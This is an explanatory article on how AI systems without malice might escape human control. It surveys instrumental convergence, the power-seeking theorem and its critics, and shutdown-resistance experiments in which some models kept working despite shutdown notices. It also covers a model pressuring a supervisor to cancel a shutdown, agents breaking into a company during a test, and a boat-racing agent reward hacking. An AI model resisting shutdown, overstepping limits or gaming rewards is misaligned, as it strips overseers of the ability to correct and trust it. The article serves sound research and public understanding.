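# Loss of control over AI systems that optimise without malice: the argument and the objections

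## What the claim says: losing control of AI that means no harm

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or replace an AI system, or a process that AI systems run. Researchers, AI companies and governments discuss it as a possible cause of very large disasters, including human extinction. In one version of this worry, people lose control even though the system has no ill will toward anyone and its makers intend no harm.

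This could happen in two ways. In the agent route, AI systems pursue objectives, and their actions defeat people's attempts to correct them. In the momentum route, companies and states give control away through many separate decisions to hand over tasks or cut safeguards, because rivals are doing the same. Both routes are disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe would require neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine, but concede that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

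### Malice, indifference, ignorance and rule-breaking

Malice is the wish to do harm for its own sake. A man who keys his neighbour's car out of hatred acts from malice. A driver who sees a pedestrian beside a puddle and drives through it anyway, because slowing down is a nuisance, is indifferent to whether the pedestrian gets wet. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest without knowing she is allergic acts in ignorance. A courier who blocks a fire exit to make his last delivery on time knowingly breaks a rule for an ordinary goal.

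These differences matter because they call for different remedies. Telling the host about the allergy would have stopped him or her, but the driver had already seen the puddle, and the courier probably knew the parking rules.

These words describe an AI system's design and behaviour and imply nothing about feelings. A system is indifferent to something if its objective neither rewards nor penalises a change in it. It knowingly breaks a rule if its information includes the rule and it acts against the rule to reach a goal, as OpenAI's agents may have done when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against describing machines in terms of ambition or resentment, because this makes the danger appear to depend on a humanlike hostility that the argument never assumes.

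### Objectives, rewards and agents

An objective is the measure a system uses to choose among possible actions, such as points in a game or parcels per hour. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on that measure. Most objectives are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something people want but can't easily measure, as exam marks are for learning.

An AI agent is a system that works towards a given goal through a series of actions, with little supervision. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to the user.

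Many agents get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A person or a program scores the system's attempts at a task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system may be very good at the task. The engineers write the scoring rule but not the behaviour, and they often can't explain in detail how the system produces it. HSToday, a security news site, similarly describes modern systems as independently developing strategies to meet an objective. It notes that this can go wrong if engineers specify the wrong objective, or if the system learns the right one incorrectly or carries it out in a way nobody expected.

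### From Wiener's bottle factory to the agent route

Both the technique and the worry are decades old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described checkers programs that gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then chose the move with the highest total. Between games, a learning version used the record of past games to look for the weights that best distinguished wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

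Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is too strong a conclusion to draw from checkers, since a programmer who can no longer beat his machine can still unplug it. His better argument is that a machine may act so much faster than people can follow that their criticism comes too late to matter. The power to intervene is then no help, because nobody knows in time that they should use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over for lack of feedback about where the limbs are.

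Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The paperclip maximiser, a later and more famous thought experiment, is similar. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

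The agent route extends this thought to systems that can plan. Its premises run roughly as follows:

1. Capable AI systems pursue objectives, over many steps and with real tools.
2. The objectives are imperfect: they omit or misstate some of what people want.
3. Pursuing an imperfect objective can conflict with human correction, since a system that people switch off or retrain may do worse by that objective.
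4. Correction can fail, because people notice too late or because the system gets round them.
5. The failure can spread to other systems and institutions, and can become permanent.

The first two premises describe, at least in part, systems that already exist. The third is conditional. Staying switched on or gaining resources would help with many goals, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention; much depends on the system and the constraints on it. The fifth premise involves permanent failure, which has no precedent, so anyone who asserts it has to extrapolate. Research on badly specified objectives can establish that a particular kind of fault is real, but it can't by itself provide a probability of extinction.

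Wiener's concern took several decades to become a research field. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues set out practical problems such as unintended side effects and faulty reward specifications. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that the central difficulty with advanced AI is aligning machine objectives with human values, more than intelligence itself. Companies have since taken up the concern, as have governments and their advisers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds loss of control, or something close to it, in the safety policies of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk.

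### The momentum route

Nothing in the second argument requires a machine to misbehave. Every system may do exactly what its operator ordered.

1. Keeping control costs money, time or performance.
2. Rivals who skip that cost gain an advantage, so competition penalises whoever pays it.
3. Companies and states therefore give up control in steps, most of which look minor when they take them.
4. The steps become hard to reverse.

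"Momentum" has no settled technical meaning in the AI debate. Chin and colleagues report misuse, misalignment (a system whose objectives differ from what people intend) and structural risk as the common categories. The first three premises of the momentum route draw on structural risk, and the fourth draws on an idea from the history of technology.

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to sorting harms into accidents and misuse because it directs attention to the last link in the causal chain, the careless engineer or the bad user, when sometimes the problem is the situation that everybody faces. They cite the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still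 dispute, this helped to start and widen the First World War, although the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Their AI example is smaller and better documented. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. This is good evidence that competitive pressure can lead people to remove a safeguard. It is weaker evidence for the more ambitious structural claim that the level of risk would stay much the same even if one party behaved differently,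 because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on.

The pressure may be harder to relieve among states, because no higher authority can impose a common rule on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed, but an adversary could reason the same way.

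None of this settles who deserves blame, and the momentum route is compatible with plenty of it. In a comment under the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

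The idea behind the fourth premise is "technological momentum", a concept from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electric power spread between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that once a large technology is in wide use, engineers have built their expertise around it, factories make its specialised parts, and banks have invested heavily in it. Other paths remain possible but become very expensive. *Momentum*, an essay on the same concept, illustrates the closely related notion of path dependence with the American car. Private motoring led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, after which most people in the affected cities could hardly do without a car.

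Hughes's momentum doesn't depend on rivalry, since even a monopoly can have it. His concept therefore explains why a society might struggle to take back what it has handed over, but competition has to explain why it handed it over.

Hughes was no fatalist. He told American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that technology is quite tamable, and his history includes small-town councils in Victorian England that delayed electrification for years. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds further phases to his account of how large systems develop, and as its title indicates, momentum need not be the last phase. This is a problem for the strongest version of the momentum route, because the historical record supports the claim that momentum is hard to reverse, but not that it is permanent.

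Believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. An executive who is certain that a rival will build a system anyway has a reason to build it first, whether or not that certainty is justified.

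### How official documents describe loss of control

Three official texts describe loss of control, and they set the bar at different heights.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to risks from humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full passage. The possible sources listed there, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal, are all things that a model might do. The list doesn't include competition between companies, so the wording fits the agent route far better than the momentum route.

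The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, describes an outcome in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and people have "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. It separates active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The 2026 edition also describes systems outside anyone's control. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as the abilities that could bring this about. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the 2026 edition places the risk among malfunctions and that regaining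 control could be expensive or impossible. It adds that some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does not define "loss of control", but it requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law's separate category of "catastrophic risk" includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage. Because of the single-incident condition, a slow surrender of control over twenty years would not qualify.

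If an agent ignored a stop command for ten minutes until an engineer cut the power, and nobody was hurt, the European wording would arguably cover the episode. The International AI Safety Report's wording would not, because there was a clear way to regain control. A developer in California would have no injury to report.

Chin and colleagues see a deeper problem in much of the literature, which discusses loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on. The definition is useful for the momentum route but very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense was possible long before anyone had to worry about superhuman machines.

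### How bad, and how to judge a case

A local accident, such as the Uber crash, harms particular people or a single firm and leaves everyone else able to respond. A catastrophe does severe damage across countries or to civilisation as a whole, though the survivors may be able to rebuild. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to steer their society, and it can happen to people who are alive and well off. Extinction means that no humans remain. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and the irreversible collapse or disempowerment of humanity.

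Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that someone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail for populations that live scattered across the world in very different circumstances. A financial collapse or a regional war doesn't show that. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain something else, which is how authority passes to AI systems, people's influence erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone isn't enough, because a ministry that lets software assess benefit claims still has control while it employs people who can overrule the software and can cancel the contract. Ruling out one outcome also doesn't rule out the others, since a society could be safe from extinction and still lose its say over its own future.

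Three questions follow for any case that someone offers as evidence:

1. **Did the claimed mechanism produce the harm?** A vandal or a plain programming slip can do the same damage as an imperfect objective, so the damage alone proves little.
2. **Would the mechanism grow with capability?** A car that mistakes a shadow for a wall should get safer as its vision improves. A system that exploits gaps in a scoring rule may find more of them as it gets better at searching.
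3. **Did correction fail, and where?** People may be unable to stop a system, unwilling to bear the cost of stopping it, or unaware that they should. In Wiener's factory the switch presumably worked throughout those six months, and the owner didn't know that he needed it.

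## The paperclip maximiser: why an indifferent system might seek resources or resist shutdown

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a factory that nobody can stop, unlike Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner could have stopped production had he known that he should. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence, a machine whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of people, with the single arbitrary goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In the version retold in Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips*, the machine puts all its effort into acquiring paperclips and improving itself so that it can acquire more. It resists every attempt to divert it, and eventually turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

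The machine has no hostility towards people, but they occupy land and consist of matter that it could use for something else, and its objective gives no weight to leaving them alone. Bostrom used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A reader who expects such an intelligent machine to get bored of paperclips or feel pity is assuming that it has human feelings. The example illustrates the range of possible goals and does not predict that an AI will make paperclips, since the same reasoning also allows for a superintelligence whose only goal is to serve humanity.

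Much of the danger comes from the goal of making "as many as possible". A cap would help, though perhaps less than expected, since a machine that can never be certain it has made exactly a hundred paperclips may gain something by counting them again. A deadline can help more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery.

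### Almost any goal, and the same few subgoals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the story into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one that it pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

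This is a claim about what could exist. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible in our universe. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and behave accordingly. But a machine could discover that something is wrong without caring about it, just as a con artist can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

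Orthogonality doesn't establish which goals are likely, and engineers don't choose goals at random. Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. He sets this worry aside to test the rest of Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued something similar in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Both expected an advanced system to try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

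Omohundro's word "drives" can mislead, because these tendencies follow from the goal and nobody has to build them in. If engineers switch the paperclip machine off, it makes no more paperclips. If they give it a new goal, such as making staples, there will be fewer paperclips than there might have been. A cleverer version would find better ways to make paperclips, and steel and electricity would help it make more. The reasoning is much the same if the goal is to calculate digits of pi.

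In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It doesn't need a fear of death, or a grand or endless goal, to have this reason. But the argument depends on fetching the coffee being the robot's only objective. If the objective also gave even moderate weight to what the robot's owner wants, fighting her to stay on would be a poor way to achieve it.

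### The theorem, by a worked example

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

An agent must choose between a shutdown state, where it will stay for ever, and a junction. From the junction it can move to one of three other end states, A, B or C, where it will also stay for ever. Each of the four end states has a reward, a number measuring how well that state serves the agent's objective. Only long-run reward matters, so the moment spent at the junction does not count.

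Suppose an observer knows nothing about the objective and treats the four rewards as independent draws from one continuous distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Entering shutdown is best only if the shutdown state has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best state is shutdown with probability 1/4 and lies behind the junction with probability 3/4, in which case avoiding shutdown is optimal. With *k* states behind the junction, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 1/2 for one state, 9/10 for nine and 99/100 for ninety-nine. The calculation places no value on survival itself, and avoiding shutdown is usually optimal only because most of the possible outcomes lie behind the junction.

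Turner and colleagues' theorem holds without the lottery. The numbers 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers, even if the designers' original arrangement put the highest one on shutdown. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that most of these arrangements do.

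The general result is weaker than 3/4 but covers far more environments. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, so that each outcome in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time with a finite list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The shutdown result applies when γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters.

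"Power" in the title has a technical meaning too, namely the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward that an agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't influence it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two end states has a power that approaches 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, as the agent becomes more patient. The power is exactly 2/3 if the agent is already in one of the end states and can either stay or move to the other.

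Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen forever, whereas other directions can lead to thousands of long-run patterns of play. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

### The assumptions behind the result

Five assumptions do most of the work.

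1. **The agent acts optimally.** Turner and colleagues concede that learned behaviour in complicated environments rarely is optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the approach in 2022 to some decision-makers that fall short of the optimum.
2. **The agent is patient.** At γ = 0 it compares only the very next states. If the junction's own reward comes from the same distribution as the others, the 3/4 in the example falls to 1/2.
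3. **Shutdown is one state with no exit, while staying on leads to several.** This partly reflects how the modeller draws the map.
4. **The environment is finite and fully visible.** The agent always knows which state it is in, which is seldom true outside a game.
5. **Every shuffle counts equally.** Designers choose rewards for a purpose, and training favours some objectives over others.

The fifth is the most important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

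They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, a step the paperclip story needs. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

### Gallow: random goals lead to less than Bostrom thought

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational machine would do. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities of it preferring each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

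Choices that unfold over time produce two more biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and the other towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the machine is offered a prize each day, and the game ends once it takes one. It will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. This closely resembles the junction in the worked example, so Gallow and Turner's group agree here.

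They disagree about survival. Gallow imagines a machine choosing between a safe option, which keeps it running but ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of destruction. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. A machine with random desires will probably play, since many more of its possible plans involve playing. A bias towards having more choices therefore does not guarantee a bias towards survival. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, and he judges the convergence thesis "mostly false" with "grains of truth".

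The best reply is that the roulette game is unusual because its safe option ends all further choice. For a machine at work in the world, shutdown is normally what ends further choice. Gallow also concedes that a system likely to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people switch it off in order to change them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct such a machine. That concession is almost enough to support the third premise of the agent route, that pursuing an imperfect objective can conflict with correction.

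Gallow's argument succeeds against its target, Bostrom's much larger claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. A machine may be somewhat more likely to attack humanity than to take up a given harmless activity, and still be unlikely to do either.

Other philosophers dispute even what remains of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

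### Thorstad: wanting money is not robbing a bank

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent can find power useful without trying to take over the world. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A catastrophe would require agents to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and to find that outcome acceptable. Showing that power would be useful to many agents, or even that many would seek some of it, doesn't establish this.

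Thorstad is equally unconvinced by the argument from shuffling a system's values. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values make him a criminal. But nobody would conclude that the real man is honest by luck, because his values came from his upbringing and weren't assigned at random. Thorstad argues that a machine with a reasonable capacity to learn values wouldn't get them at random either.

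His cleverest objection uses the theorem's own reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states in which the agent could settle, against the three behind the junction in the worked example, the same arithmetic makes Dreamland optimal with probability 9/12. That is 3/4 again, but now "most" agents choose to enter Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this result, which would mean that the danger has an easy fix. If the defender instead objects that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

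The second answer is better, and it still leaves the defender with an argument. Objectives worth giving to a machine usually concern the outside world. Someone who wants coffee, profits or a cure for cancer cares about differences between states of the world, not between sheep. That is a reason to expect useful agents to prefer staying on until their work is done. But it depends on a claim about the objectives people actually give to machines, which the theorem doesn't establish.

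In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the mathematics closer to training. They considered only reward functions that fit everything an agent met in training, and treated all of those as equally likely. In suitable new situations, most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and that current AI systems also apply much of what they learn from familiar cases to new ones. This is a fair criticism of treating the reward functions as equally likely. Only experiments can establish how reliably the lessons carry over.

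Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours in order to run more trials. In a small experiment in the paper on power-seeking, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model that he calls far from the best, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer weakens the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction too literally. But it is poor evidence of how a system would act, because a system can answer a hypothetical question well and still behave badly when it has tools and a score to raise.

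### LeCun and Salib: no instinct, and no wish for an heir

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that intelligence does not entail a drive for self-preservation. In his view, animals have that drive because they evolved it, and people need not build it into machines. Turner and colleagues cite him and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating AI systems as if they were people.

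LeCun is right that AI systems need not have a survival instinct, but the coffee robot has a reason to stay on without one. That reason comes from its task and would disappear with the task. LeCun's objection is still useful because designers influence the objective and could make accepting shutdown part of it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib has questioned another item on the list, self-improvement. He argues that an AI system that builds a more capable successor risks being displaced by it, since the successor may have other goals. People face the same problem with AI. A rational system might therefore choose not to build a successor. This is a good argument against assuming that any capable system will try to build a better one as fast as it can.

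However, this argument relies on a conflict between two convergent subgoals, since the system's only reason to hesitate is to preserve its current goals. A system that could reliably pass on its goals, or that expected people to replace it soon anyway, would have less reason to hesitate. The argument also doesn't weaken the case that a system might seek resources or resist shutdown.

### Could designers build a machine that accepts shutdown?

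In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. Under his conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to stop it being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on the request, and a machine's could too, for two reasons. Its objective may give weight to respecting people's wishes, and a request to stop also carries information. If the owner shouts "stop" at the coffee robot, she may have seen something the robot has not detected, such as the toddler behind it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues built a formal approach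 on this idea, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do.

The approach depends on that uncertainty, because a paperclip maximiser already certain of its objective would learn from a shout only that someone may be about to interrupt production. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts catastrophe must defend the assumption that advanced systems will remain badly confused about human wishes, or unmoved by them, even after an emphatic warning. This demand seems fair, but people who want to rely on such systems must show that the systems will understand those wishes and act on them.

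A different method removes the agent's preference for running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid games to collect coins while remaining neutral about how long the game lasts. In an example Thorstad works through, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, whereas Cullen's agent chooses randomly between the two lengths and plays well in either.

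At least in toy worlds, engineers can train an agent without the usual preference for staying on. Thorstad objects that this neutral agent will keep passing up the longer game however many coins it offers. A company selling such an agent would be at a disadvantage against rivals whose agents take the extra coins.

### What happened when researchers tried to switch models off

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has run the best-known shutdown experiments, beginning in 2025. Thorstad considers the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive assessment so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to switch it off. The researchers counted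 a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had orders to finish a task and no reason to think shutdown was more than an interruption.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In a 2025 reanalysis, they told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model with a strong tendency to preserve itself ought to have resisted, but these models cooperated when given what could be seen as a good reason.

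Schlatter and colleagues (2026) also tested clearer instructions. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the current task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 per cent.

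Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour, but the 67 per cent suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The sharp fall at the end suggests a conflict over which order ranks higher more than an attachment to staying on. This is only partly reassuring, because Russell's robot has no attachment to staying on either, and an operator who needs a system to stop won't much care whether it is resisting to preserve itself or to finish its maths.

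Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the test, that it was a single study of a single task, and that most of the resistance came from one model, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. The three most resistant models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The study supports the modest claim that some capable systems have put a task ahead of a stop command. It gives little reason to think that a system would do so if people urgently explained that it was about to cause a disaster.

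Some of the more dramatic evidence is weaker. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it described an experiment, widely reported afterwards, that used fictional emails and in which the model tried to make a supervisor call off a planned shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, urges caution about this kind of research. It compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

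Palisade's repeated runs are stronger evidence than an anecdote. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because a high resistance rate alone doesn't show whether the cause is a convergent subgoal, a survival instinct or a misunderstanding. A better experiment would vary a condition on which these explanations make different predictions, such as whether the task is finished. Resistance that serves the task should stop once the task is done, whereas resistance from a survival instinct should continue.

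### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a mess?

Every action the paperclip maximiser takes serves the same wrong goal. Real systems might instead make a different mistake each time they fail.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by splitting errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For example, two thermostats might both be set to 20 degrees. One always settles at 23, while the other settles at 17 half the time and at 23 the other half. Both are always wrong by three degrees, but the first thermostat's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and calculated the share of the error that came from variance, which they call incoherence.

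Across all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

This is evidence against seeing today's models as small paperclip maximisers. Turning the Earth into factories would take an enormous number of steps, and the measured failures look less like the pursuit of a single goal as efforts get longer. An incoherent system can still do serious damage, but it would probably be worse than a coherent one at defeating repeated human attempts to stop it.

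The measure has limits as a guide to loss of control. Incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise even if the systematic errors stay just as large. It also compares separate attempts, so if a model pursued a wrong goal consistently throughout one run in a hundred and did its job properly in the rest, most of its error would count as variance.

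## The boat-race agent: how optimising a stand-in measure causes side effects

The best-known real case of an AI system steadily pursuing the wrong thing comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI trained an agent to play in 2016, using reinforcement learning. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also race well.

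The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The score was a proxy for racing well, and the agent was very good at raising it. Its circling is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The fires and collisions were side effects that the agent had no reason to avoid as long as it kept scoring points.

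DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning small rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn than a single reward at the end. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. A safer kind gives each position on the course a value and rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves. Moving from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2 points, and moving back loses 2. A full circle therefore earns nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap.

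*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that even a small reward of the wrong kind can be enough to misdirect an agent. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but commits the agent to about 1,000 steps in which it earns nothing, an average of roughly 0.1 points per step. If the designer also gives the agent 5 points for each step it spends at a useful halfway point, it earns the most by staying there forever.

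The boat's behaviour is good evidence for the second premise of the agent route, that objectives omit or misstate some of what people want. It is not evidence that correction fails, because the researchers could see what the boat was doing and nothing stopped them from changing the reward.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can fail in more than one way, and some ways are much worse than others.

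In the mildest case, the measure is noisy. Suppose a school admits the applicants with the highest exam marks, and each mark is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally and follow bell curves. Applicants who score 20 marks above average will then be, on average, only 10 marks above average in ability. The new pupils will be less able than the school expected, but they will still be better than average, and the school would get even better pupils by being more selective.

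The boat's case is worse because scoring more points didn't improve its racing at all. Something similar can happen when a measure leaves out something people care about and the system can raise its score by sacrificing it.

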